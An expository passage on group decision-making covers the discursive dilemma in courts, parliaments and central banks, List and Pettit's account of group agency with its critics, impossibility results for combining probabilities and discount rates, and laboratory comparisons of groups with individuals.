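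When members of a large electorate lean the same way, cycles become very rare, but these contradictions can become almost certain. If each member of a large group has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, both premises will pass, but only about 36% of members will accept the conclusion, so the majority will reject it. The same contradiction arises for any chance between 50% and about 71%. But contradictions almost disappear if members are more likely than not to reject one of the premises.

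These calculations treat each member's views on the two premises as independent. A judge who sympathises with the plaintiff may lean towards yes on both, which would make contradictions less common.

### Courts

In *National Mutual v. Tidewater* (1949), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could let residents of Washington, D.C., bring certain lawsuits in federal courts. One argument was that the District counted as a state for this purpose, and another was that Congress could rely on its power to govern the District. Two justices accepted only the first argument, three accepted only the second, and four accepted neither. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four, although a majority rejected each argument, the first by seven to two and the second by six to three.

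The Court had followed the justices' votes on the outcome in 1949, but in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) it followed their votes on the issues. The defendant had confessed to a fellow prisoner who was a paid FBI informant, and the prosecution used the confession at his trial. By five votes to four, the justices found that the confession was coerced. A different majority of five held that using a coerced confession at trial could be a harmless error, which might not justify a new trial. By five to three, the justices found that this error was not harmless, so the defendant got a new trial. Yet only four justices would have supported a new trial based solely on their own views of the issues. Justice Kennedy thought that the confession was not coerced, but he accepted his colleagues' finding that it was and supplied the fifth vote.

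Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, find it perhaps surprising that researchers have found very few such cases, since the Court takes on hard questions and must give reasons. One explanation is that the Court's opinions show how each justice would decide the case but may not show what each thinks about every issue. The paradox could therefore be either rare or hard to detect.

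The legal scholar David Cohen looked for one form of this contradiction. When an earlier ruling may govern a case, the justices have to decide whether the ruling is still good law, whether it applies, and whether to uphold it. Cohen found eleven decisions before 2010 in which the Court's answers amounted to yes, yes and no. Friedman and Weymark add *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), though this depends on how one reads Justice Scalia's separate opinion. They also cite examples that Philippe Mongin and Samuel Ferey found in the deliberations of France's Constitutional Court. These examples establish that the contradiction occurs in important cases, but not how often.

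### Parliaments and central banks

A parliament can reject every proposal on a list even if each of its members supports one. In February 2003 the British House of Commons voted on proposals for choosing the members of the House of Lords, which ranged from appointing all of them to electing all of them, and rejected every one. On 27 March 2019 it rejected all eight Brexit proposals it voted on, including leaving the European Union without a deal and cancelling Brexit if that was the only way to avoid leaving without a deal.

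A parliament that rejects every option on a list contradicts itself only if it also accepts that at least one of them has to happen. In 2003 the Commons could leave the Lords as it was, and it did. The Brexit votes came closer to a contradiction, because Britain had to leave with a deal, leave without one or stay. But a majority might have supported a deal that wasn't on the list. Some members may also have voted against options they could accept, hoping to get one they preferred, so the results don't reliably show what the majority believed.

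The problem can arise with numbers instead of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a central bank's three-member committee sets interest rates. Each member estimates how far inflation will exceed its target and how much the bank should raise rates for each point of excess, then multiplies the two to get the total rate increase.

| | Excess inflation, in points | Rate rise per point of excess | Preferred rate rise, in points |
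|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Member 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The committee raises the rate by a quarter of a point if it votes on the rate directly, but by a full point if it votes on the two estimates and multiplies the results. The vote on the rate is stable, since two members have the same favourite. But if the bank also publishes the median estimates to explain its decision, investors who multiply them will expect a rise four times as large.

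## Whether a group with repaired judgments is an agent

When a court repairs contradictory findings, it ends up with a consistent set of positions, at least one of which most of its judges reject. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group that manages this reliably can be an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own on which it acts. In outline:

1. An agent has to keep its attitudes (its beliefs and goals) consistent, and has to make up its mind on the main questions it faces.
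2. A group that votes on each proposition separately can't be sure of doing this, because its majorities may contradict one another.
3. When they do, a group that still answers every question consistently must hold at least one view that most of its members reject.
4. So the group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes. Nobody can work out its view on a proposition just by counting the members who accept it.

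The third step holds for any method of repair, since a consistent set of answers must differ from a contradictory one on at least one question. A group could avoid this by leaving a question open, so the first step requires more than consistency.

List and Pettit conclude that such groups are "agents in their own right". Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, places this claim between two older ones. Hobbes thought that a group becomes an agent when its members authorise a few people to speak and act for all of them. Pettit considers this kind of group agency redundant, because we could say everything about such a group by talking about its members. The other tradition, which Pettit traces to Hegel but finds mysterious, holds that some force beyond the members brings the group to life. In Pettit's own theory, the members alone make the group an agent, but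 its views can still differ from theirs.

### Checking each vote against the record

Pettit holds that group agents are "made, not born". Members make one by adopting a way of deciding that keeps the group's positions consistent. Voting only on the premises is one such way. In another, which List and Pettit call the straw-vote procedure, members compare each new vote with what the group has already decided. If the two conflict, the members list the possible revisions, including reversing the new vote, and vote on which to make.

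Suppose the political party that voted in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence has three equal wings, all opposed to borrowing. The country's surplus can pay for either promise but not both.

| | Cut taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wing 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Wing 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

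In September, the party votes against cutting other spending. The chair checks the record and announces that the party can't afford its own programme. It can drop the tax cut, drop the defence increase or accept the spending cuts. Suppose wings 2 and 3 would each rather accept the spending cuts than give up the promise they voted for. Wings 1 and 2 then vote for the spending cuts over dropping the tax cut, and wings 1 and 3 vote for them over dropping the defence increase. The party's decisions in January and June thus lead it to adopt spending cuts that two of its three wings opposed.

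The procedure can fail because the vote on what to revise can itself cycle, as Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* This happens in the party if wing 2 would rather drop the tax cut than accept the spending cuts, and wing 1 would rather drop the defence increase than the tax cut. Majorities then prefer accepting the spending cuts to dropping the defence increase, dropping the defence increase to dropping the tax cut, and dropping the tax cut to accepting the spending cuts. The party would need a further rule, such as letting its leader choose.

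### Who does the making?

If group agents are made, someone has to make them. Townsend worries that the obvious candidate is the group itself, which would already have to be an agent to do so.

He begins by asking why a contradiction should trouble a group. Suppose a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of the evening's two programmes, *Game of Thrones* and *Mad Men*. Two say yes, but two oppose dropping *Game of Thrones* and two oppose dropping *Mad Men*. Their majority answers are as inconsistent as the party's, but the viewers don't need to repair them, because three strangers aren't expected to have a joint policy on what to broadcast. They would have a problem if they gave the same answers after pooling their money and buying the station.

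Groups face pressure to be consistent when their members have something to do together. Pettit explains this through the idea of a joint intention. Each member intends that they promote some purpose together and intends to do their own part. They form these intentions because they believe the others have formed similar ones, and all of them are aware of this. Only individuals have these intentions, so a set of people can have a reason to organise themselves before any group agent exists.

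Townsend allows that this may explain the pressure, but argues that Pettit's account of the response to it is incoherent, because adopting a procedure for reasoning together seems to be something the group does, and a group that isn't yet an agent can't do anything. He tentatively suggests that becoming a group agent also depends on whether other people recognise the group as one. Some philosophers think that individuals develop in a similar way, becoming trustworthy because others trust them first.

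The puzzle seems less serious if the members can adopt the procedure one by one. People sign the papers that set up a company before the company exists, and each can do so for private reasons. Outsiders can also write the rules, as a legislature does when it creates a court. Townsend's suggestion may still be right about what happens once the procedure is in place, because a party whose voters and rivals never held it to its promises would have little reason to check the record.

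### Does an agent have to be this consistent?

In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), his review of the book, the economist Robert Sugden attacks the first step of the argument by denying that groups need to meet List and Pettit's standard of rationality. The comparison with individuals supports him, because most people's choices between the gambles in the Allais paradox contradict each other, and nobody concludes that these people aren't agents.

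List and Pettit can reply that they never asked for perfection. Townsend reports that Pettit describes standards of rationality as helping an agent do better as an agent if it meets them reliably. Contradictions do the most harm when they directly affect what a group does. A company can publish two incompatible accounts of its own history and keep operating, but if its board orders the same factory to close and to expand, the manager can't follow both orders.

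That makes consistency a matter of degree, and real groups can function with a good deal of inconsistency. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, give the example of the International Accounting Standards Board. Over a hundred countries have adopted its rules, and it keeps a "conceptual framework" of definitions so that its standards will fit together. The Board withdrew a proposed standard after critics noticed that its definition of a liability clashed with the framework. But a published standard on financial instruments used a very similar definition and remained in force. Companies went on filing accounts under the Board's rules despite this contradiction about one of the most basic concepts in accounting.

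Alexander and Morley put this down to the difficulty of thinking through the implications of many pages of regulation. If so, a single author could have made the same mistake, and clashing majorities did not cause the contradiction. They accept consistency as a reasonable aim for a group, but are less convinced that a group must always reach a decision. A committee that puts off a hard decision may find that later events settle it.

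Several philosophers raised related doubts in a 2012 *Episteme* symposium on the book. Gerald Gaus, in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), calls List and Pettit's approach "constructivist" and contrasts it with an "ecological" one. Roughly, a constructivist looks for rationality in procedures that somebody designed, whereas an ecological theorist looks for it in how people's habits and rules work out in practice. A research field, for example, can discover a lot while its members contradict one another, and an official position on every question might even slow it down. List and Pettit could accept this, because a field that learns from disagreement doesn't have to act as one body, as a court does when it orders someone to pay damages.

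A group's beliefs can also be consistent but false. Pettit's idea of rationality requires attitudes to fit the evidence as well as one another. Fabrizio Cariani's *Epistemology in Group Agency* (2012) criticises parts of the account in *Group Agency* of how well groups find the truth, but he thinks the book's methods could be redirected to meet his criticisms. His objections concern how to judge a group's beliefs and leave open whether a group has beliefs at all.

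The answer matters more when law and morality are involved. List and Pettit argue that group agents should have legal rights and responsibilities, though with more limited rights than a person. R. A. Briggs questions their view of group rights in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012). The argument from consistency can't settle this alone. It might explain why a customer should be able to hold a company to its contracts, since a company that reasons from its past commitments can keep them, but it gives no reason to think that anything matters to the company for its own sake.

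### Inside an accounting board

Alexander and Morley also ask whether the impossibility theorem behind the argument describes real groups. They compare its conditions with what they learned from interviews with 21 people, two-thirds of whom had worked for the accounting board or its predecessor.

The theorem assumes that a rule must handle every combination of consistent views, but selection and factions both reduce the range of views on a board. Two men chose all fourteen of the Board's first members, and a former member recalled that most were "of like mind". Many favoured fair value accounting, which records what a company owns and owes at current market prices. The Board later split into advocates and opponents of this approach. Two camps that vote as blocs will never produce the court's contradiction, because the larger camp wins every vote and its views are consistent.

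List and Pettit expect such luck to end, arguing that even experts with no conflicts of interest will disagree in ways that don't fall into a convenient pattern. Their condition also covers combinations of views that could arise, so a board that has so far avoided the dangerous ones hasn't shown that its procedure is safe.

The theorem also treats all members alike, whereas some Board members had more influence than others. Interviewees said that the fair value group had forceful personalities and dominated discussion. Some of their opponents were not native English speakers and found it harder to be heard. The Board's technical staff were supposed to draft proposals independently, but some members gave them text to insert verbatim, and some helped recruit the staff. List and Pettit allow for unequal influence, suggesting that a group might let different members decide different questions,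 but they had in mind a useful division of labour, not a few members wearing down the rest.

An episode from 1995 raises a more serious problem for List and Pettit. The Board's predecessor had three years to produce core standards. If it failed, the international body of stock-exchange regulators would endorse none of its work. To save time, it copied much of an American standard on financial instruments and approved it after very little discussion of the technical details. Its position on each provision therefore didn't depend on what its members thought of that provision. The fourth step describes exactly this independence, but the explanation for it refers only to individuals, who feared that their organisation would lose its authority.

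Alexander and Morley conclude that even if a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes, we may still be able to explain them through its members. One case is enough to establish that, but not to show how many groups are like this. The interviewees also recommended one another, so they may have shared a particular view of the Board's disputes.

### A more complex rule

Perhaps the party's September decision looks independent of its members only because the argument leaves out some of their attitudes. Flanagan notes that the straw-vote procedure in List and Pettit's example is itself a rule. The result follows from each wing's views on taxes, defence and cuts, and on which decision to revise. The members' attitudes still determine the party's, but through a more complex rule than counting votes on each proposition.

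Flanagan argues that we can know what a group intends only if a rule derives its intentions from its members' votes. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing what is going on in her brain. A group can't speak for itself, so its spokesperson has to find out what it decided, which means knowing how the members voted and which rule turns their votes into a decision. But no acceptable rule can guarantee that a group's intentions will always fit its beliefs. Flanagan therefore keeps the rule and gives up full rationality. People do much the same when they say that the US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Tidewater*, whatever its majorities thought of the arguments. He still makes the minimal requirement that a group's intentions not cycle.

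Flanagan's claim about how we learn a group's intentions may be too strong. Even without knowing how a car company's board votes, a rival can infer from the factory it builds and the engineers it hires that it plans to make lorries. He thinks behaviour alone can't reveal a decision as specific as offering a particular contract, but many of a group's aims are broader.

Acceptance, which is weaker than belief, might also restore a simple link between the group and its members. After the straw vote, all three wings may be willing to accept the spending cuts as party policy, even though two of them still think the cuts are a mistake. But they agree only because the procedure has already produced an answer, so their agreement doesn't explain how the party reached it.

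List and Pettit accept that a group's agency depends wholly on how its members are organised and behave, and they describe its independence as a matter of what observers can know. A journalist who polled the party's members about spending cuts in September would predict that the party would reject them. She would predict better by reading its earlier promises and assuming that it means to keep them. Alexander and Morley reply that if this is all "irreducible" means, someone with enough time and information could still explain the group through its members, so the word is too strong. Both sides agree about how the party reached its decision, but they disagree about whether it is useful or misleading to say that the party has a mind of its own.

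### Does a legislature have intentions?

Judges face a version of this question when a statute is unclear and they ask what the legislature intended. Kenneth Shepsle, who explained how committee systems keep legislatures stable, denied in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* that a legislature intends anything. There is plenty of evidence from voting to support him. Members who vote for the same measure may have opposite aims, as perhaps with the Powell amendment on school funding, or may be repaying a favour. The final text can also reflect the purposes of whoever set the agenda.

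Richard Ekins is among the legal scholars who defend legislative intent. Members of a legislature share a procedure and know that a bill becomes law if it passes. In Pettit's terms, they can have a joint intention to make law by majority vote, even if their motives differ and they disagree about every bill. So when a majority passes a bill, it is reasonable to say that the legislature meant to enact that text.

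Judges usually want a much fuller intention than this. Flanagan's test helps to locate the difficulty, because the voting rule identifies what the legislature enacted but not why. Members could also vote on a statement of purpose, but different majorities might support the purpose and the provisions, so the purpose could conflict with the provisions, as a court's findings can conflict with one another. To prevent that, the legislature would have to check its statutes against one another and revise them, as the party does with its promises.

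A legislature could adopt a procedure that repairs inconsistent judgments, so the theorems do not rule out a legislature that is consistent by design. It would then be an agent if agency requires only forming goals and acting on them with reasonable consistency. But if an agent must also know its own mind as a person does, without having to count the votes, no change to the rules of procedure would make the legislature an agent.

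## Groups that disagree about probabilities and about the future

A board deciding whether to build a factory has to judge how likely demand is to hold up and how much profits ten years away should count today. Its directors can disagree about both, even if each reasons consistently. The board then has to combine their probabilities and discount rates as well as their preferences.

### When everyone accepts the same odds

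The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group can combine its members' preferences consistently if they agree about probabilities. The theorem, as summarised in *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022), is that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects the members' unanimous preferences, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

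Suppose two organisers are choosing between an outdoor book fair and an indoor talk, and both accept a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The table shows their utilities.

| | Fair, dry | Fair, rain | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Organiser 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 14 | 2 | 8 |

The fair is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the first organiser and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 to the second, so both prefer it to the talk. A group that maximises the sum of their utilities values the fair at 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, which equals 6 + 3.2. Because everyone uses the same odds, the group can add up the utilities before or after multiplying by the probabilities. So when all its members prefer one option to another, the group does too, and because it has a utility function, its preferences can't cycle.

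Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Harsanyi's group uses the strength of its members' preferences, while Arrow allowed only their rankings. But someone still has to choose the weights. Multiplying one organiser's utilities by ten doesn't change her own choices, but it makes them count ten times as much in the group's sum. Danan notes that the weights are almost arbitrary unless something fixes the scale of each member's utilities.

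### An agreement to fight

The method fails when members disagree about the odds. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to dying. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to him, and both want to fight.

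If the group gives the two men equal weight, the average utility is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel whatever odds it uses, even though both men prefer to fight. With unequal weights, and a group probability for each man's victory that lies between the two men's own estimates, the group will choose the duel only if it gives one man more than 97% of the weight and almost fully adopts his estimate of his own chances.

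Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979) that this problem is general. They assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never chooses an option when they would all prefer another. Under these conditions, one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

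Philippe Mongin's 1995 theorem, which he describes informally in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), doesn't require the group to combine beliefs and values separately. It applies when the members' beliefs and values differ enough and the group maximises expected utility. If the group also adopts every strict preference that all members share, it must take either its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with anyone who has a strict preference that nobody opposes, no rule can meet all these conditions.

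The group could instead add up its members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own odds. It would then choose the duel, which scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This method respects every unanimous preference and never produces a cycle, but the group no longer has beliefs separate from its goals. If one member thinks rain is likely and the other doesn't, the group will promise a prize to the first if it rains and to the second if it stays dry, even if it would be indifferent about who got the prize for certain. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) cites results by Mongin and by Chambers and Hayashi showing that groups can respect unanimity if the value of an outcome may depend in this way on the circumstances in which it occurs.

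### Which agreements should count

Mongin thinks the group should give up unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, because the citizens' reasons conflict. Gilboa and colleagues similarly claim only that the two men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong.

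This is more convincing for an outside planner than for a committee. If every director votes for a merger, none of them will object that they expect different things from it. Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and doubts that spurious agreements undermine the principle that citizens should get what they unanimously decide. A committee that votes will therefore usually respect unanimity and fail the expected-utility test.

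A group can still respect some of its members' agreements. Gilboa and colleagues require it to follow a preference all its members share only when they also agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. An ordinary average of the members' probabilities is one such sum.

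Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different restriction, under which a unanimous preference counts only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The duel fails because each man needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning, and no single set of beliefs can give both men that. An exchange of apples for pears passes if the two traders simply have different tastes. They argue that the cases differ because tastes can't be wrong, but when people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them must be.

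Even when members report the same probability, the group may be wrong to adopt it. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn that is 90% black balls and 10% white, look at it privately and put it back. A chair asks each person how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls, meaning none or two. Both answer 10%, so the average is also 10%. But anyone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%, so the chair can tell that both drew white and the number is certainly even.

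*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem against the restricted condition of 2004, since members may agree on a probability only because they have different private information. Discussion would solve the problem here, because the two people would hear each other's answers, realise that the other had also drawn white, and change their own answers to 100%. A committee that collects estimates by email and averages them loses this information.

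A group can also respect more of its members' agreements if it gives up completeness, using a range of probabilities and accepting that it may be unable to rank some options. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a result by Danan and colleagues that if the group must follow its members whenever they agree and have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes, every probability in its range must be a weighted average of probabilities its members hold.

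### Averaging probabilities and learning from evidence

Averaging causes another problem when new evidence arrives. Dietrich adds to the duel the possibility that the second man has a better weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |
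| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both then learn that there is no better weapon. If the group averages first and then updates, it gives the first man a 50/60 = 83% chance of being stronger. If the members update first, the first man assigns this a probability of 85/90 = 94% and the second assigns it 15/30 = 50%, for an average of 72%.

The two answers differ because the first man gave the news a 90% chance and the second gave it only 30%. Updating the average gives the first man three times as much weight for his better prediction, while averaging the updated probabilities gives both men equal weight.

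Dietrich points out that a group which doesn't update its own probabilities properly is open to a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a group bets on its average, and takes a fresh average of its members' probabilities after the news. A bettor can exploit it like this:

1. Before the news, the group pays £83 for a ticket that pays £100 if the first man is stronger. The bettor will refund the £83 if there is a better weapon. The group values the ticket at £83.33.
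2. The group also accepts a side bet that pays it £4 if there is no better weapon and costs it £5 if there is. It expects to gain 0.6 × £4 − 0.4 × £5 = £0.40.
3. If there is no better weapon, the group sells the ticket back for £73, because it now values the ticket at £72.22.

If there is no better weapon, the group loses £10 on the ticket and wins £4, so it is £6 down. If there is a better weapon, it gets its refund and loses £5. It loses either way, although each bet looked good when the group accepted it.

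The group could avoid this by updating its first average instead of asking the members again. But it would then have to ignore its members' current opinions, which is awkward for a committee that votes afresh at each meeting.

Another solution is geometric pooling. With two members, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The first man is then 80% likely to be stronger after the news, whether the group pools or updates first. Dietrich proves that a group must combine probabilities geometrically and utilities by a weighted sum if it maximises expected utility, updates correctly, changes its preferences smoothly as its members' preferences change, and respects unanimous indifference at least when its members share all their beliefs. The theorem assumes that there are at least three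 possible states of the world whenever there is any uncertainty.

So a group can have consistent beliefs and update them like an ideal individual, but it still rejects the original duel against both men's wishes. Its probabilities can also depend on how it describes the possibilities. With the three possibilities in the table, geometric pooling initially makes the first man 50.4% likely to be stronger, but if the group merges the last two into "the second man has the advantage", the figure becomes 50%. If one member with any weight assigns a possibility zero probability, the group does too, however likely everyone else thinks it is.

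### Members who discount the future differently

The same difficulty can arise in a group's decisions about the future, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose two members share whatever the group receives and value it equally, except that one is less patient. The impatient member has a discount factor of 0.5, so each period of delay halves the value of a benefit to that member. The patient member's factor is 0.9, and the group averages their valuations.

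| Choice, seen from today | Value of 10 at the earlier date | Value of 13 at the later date | Group's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 13 next period | 10 × 1 = 10 | 13 × 0.70 = 9.1 | Take the 10 |
| 10 in period 10 or 13 in period 11 | 10 × 0.175 = 1.75 | 13 × 0.157 = 2.04 | Wait for the 13 |

When period 10 arrives, the second choice will be identical to the first, and the group will take the 10 after all. Neither member will have changed their mind, since the impatient one always wanted the 10 and the patient one the 13. Benefits ten periods away were worth almost nothing to the impatient member, so the group planned to wait for the 13, as the patient member preferred. In period 10, the impatient member will care about the result again because the benefits will no longer be far away.

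A trader can profit from this too. Suppose the group expects 10 in period 10. It will pay 0.1 today to trade that for 13 in period 11, and in period 10 it will pay another 0.5 to reverse the trade. Both members would have been better off if the group had refused both trades.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that any weighted average of members with different discount factors has this present bias if at least two of those members have some weight. A group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 weights a benefit *t* periods away by 1/(1 + *t*). Psychologists and economists call this curve hyperbolic discounting and have used it to describe individuals who keep putting off saving or exercise.

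### Why no compromise rate works

The group might try to become consistent by adopting its own discount factor, such as 0.7. Suppose someone then proposes a change that gives each member £48 now, takes £140 from them next period and gives them £100 the period after.

| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| Impatient member, 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
| Patient member, 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |
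| Group, 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Both members want the change, one mainly for the early payment and the other mainly for the late one, but the group turns it down. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct a case like this for any group discount factor between the members' own factors. A factor outside that range fails more simply, because it makes the group more patient or less patient than every member.

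Jackson and Yariv's general theorem covers groups whose preferences fit a smooth utility function over streams of benefits. They call a group time consistent if its ranking of two streams stays the same when the group delays both equally or changes something the two have in common. If no two members have the same discount factor, a group that respects unanimity can be time consistent only by following a single member. This holds even if members value each period's benefits differently.

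Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this definition combines separate requirements. A group is time consistent in the ordinary sense if it never wants to abandon its plan. It can do this by giving up time invariance, the requirement that it apply the same preferences afresh at every date. The two-member group could calculate its weights when it is founded and use them forever. In period 10 it would still compare 1.75 with 2.04 and wait for the 13.

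This works, but by period 10 the patient member's valuation counts about 357 times as much as the impatient member's. A second group founded then, with the same two members and the same choice, would take the 10. The impatient member therefore has a strong reason to ask for the weights to be reset, so the older group needs a way to hold its members to the original ones.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. The member with the median discount factor doesn't necessarily decide the outcome, as the median councillor does with a budget. Jackson and Yariv's counterexample works with these three plans for paying out a company's money over three years (in millions of pounds). Director 1 cares only about the first year, director 2 halves the value of money for each year of delay, and director 3 counts every year equally.

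| Plan | Payments | Director 1 | Director 2 | Director 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Directors 1 and 3 prefer B to A, directors 1 and 2 prefer C to B, and directors 2 and 3 prefer A to C. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority preferences over such plans contain a cycle whenever the group has at least three members, they differ only in patience, no majority shares a discount factor, and any plan can be proposed.

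### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested whether people reverse themselves when they decide for others with different discount factors. Each of 60 subjects made 38 choices as a "planner" for a group of three. After each choice, the computer paired subjects at random and paid each one as a member of the group their partner had chosen for.

In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 whichever option the planner chose. The planner first chose between 105 units immediately and 160 one period later. The second choice delayed both payments by one period.

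| Option | Payoffs to the three members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| 160 next period | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| 105 next period | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 the period after | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

A planner who wants the highest total takes the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did. Across all such pairs, 75% of subjects were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was time consistent. If everyone had chosen at random, the chance of that much present bias would have been about 1 in 10²⁸. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

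Nobody in this experiment waited for money. Jackson and Yariv created the discount factors by changing how much each member received for tokens that stood for different periods. They showed the planners the resulting payoffs, so the planners couldn't easily see that one choice was a delayed version of another. In separate sessions that displayed the tokens and discount factors, people chose in much the same way. The experiment is good evidence that concern for everyone's total payoff leads to reversals. But each planner decided alone, so it doesn't show what a committee would do after arguing about the same choice.

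### Divided boards

Jackson and Yariv say company directors are likely to differ in patience because they differ in age and in their other investments. Directors also disagree about probabilities. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak have studied investment by directors with different beliefs, and Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino have studied boardroom deadlock.

Suppose three directors are considering a £3 million pilot to find out whether a new product appeals most to young, middle-aged or older customers. They think the three results are equally likely, but disagree about which would make a launch profitable. The first director would launch only if the product appeals most to the young, because she thinks they will tell their friends. The second would launch only if it appeals most to the middle-aged, because she thinks they have more money, and the third only if it appeals most to older customers,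 because she thinks they stay loyal. Each expects a £12 million profit from launching after her favoured result and a loss from launching after either of the others.

Any of the three board members would pay for the pilot if she owned the company, because a one-in-three chance of £12 million is worth £4 million. But whatever the pilot finds, two of the three will vote against a launch. They can all foresee this, so they unanimously reject the pilot. The board looks more cautious than any of its members, although none of them dislikes risk.

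Patience can cause a deadlock even when directors agree about the facts. Suppose two directors can replace their chief executive only if both consent, and the current one is worth nothing to either of them. Anna is available now, and Ben will be available next year. The first director values Anna at 3 a year and Ben at 2, while the second values Anna at 2 and Ben at 3. Nobody else will apply.

If they appoint Anna, the first director will veto a later switch to Ben, but if they keep the present chief executive, both will accept Ben next year. The second director therefore chooses between 2 a year starting now and 3 a year starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.5, appointing Anna is worth 4 in total and waiting for Ben is worth 3, so the second director accepts Anna. With a factor of 0.9, the totals are 20 and 27, so he vetoes her, and the company spends another year under a chief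 executive both directors want to replace.

Like the pizza committee, they would both gain from an enforceable agreement, in this case to appoint Anna for a year and then switch to Ben.

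## Experiments that compare groups with individuals

The directors in these examples reason perfectly, and only the board's decisions are inconsistent. Real people make mistakes on their own, as their choices in the Allais gambles show, so a board might still choose more consistently than its members would alone. Experimenters test this by giving the same task to individuals and to groups.

### Choosing the worse of two gambles

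In *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2007) used a task with a right answer. The state is Up or Down with equal probability, and the subjects don't know which. They draw face-down cards from the left or right side of a screen.

| | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 black, 2 white | 6 black |
| Down | 2 black, 4 white | 6 white |

In the main version, subjects draw one card from the left, see its colour and put it back. After that, they learn which colour will win $0.30 on a second draw. Suppose the first card was black and black wins. Up now has a probability of 2/3, so another draw from the left wins with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, while a draw from the right wins with probability 6/9. If the first card was white and black wins, the left is better, by 4/9 to 3/9. The prize is the same on both sides, so anyone who wants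 money has reason to choose the side with the higher chance of winning.

The experiment had 57 people deciding alone, 30 pairs and 21 groups of three. Group members could talk quietly and settle on a choice however they liked. Afterwards, subjects faced a simpler version on paper, in which they chose between a gamble with five winning numbers on a nine-sided die and one with six. The table gives the share of choices that went to the worse gamble.

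| | One person | Pairs | Trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| First card was the winning colour | 18.8% | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| First card was the losing colour | 39.9% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Both cases together | 29.4% | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Die version | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0% |

In the card task, trios clearly did better than both individuals and pairs, but the overall difference between pairs and individuals could be due to chance. The perfect score in the last row is only weak evidence that trios choose badly less often than individuals. If they chose badly equally often, 21 trios would still make no mistakes about 15% of the time.

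Some of the improvement could come from voting alone. If three people voted without discussion, and each erred independently as often as the solo subjects did, the majority would be wrong about 9% of the time after a winning card and 35% after a losing one. The trios' error rate was close to this after a winning card but far lower after a losing one, so discussion must have helped in that case.

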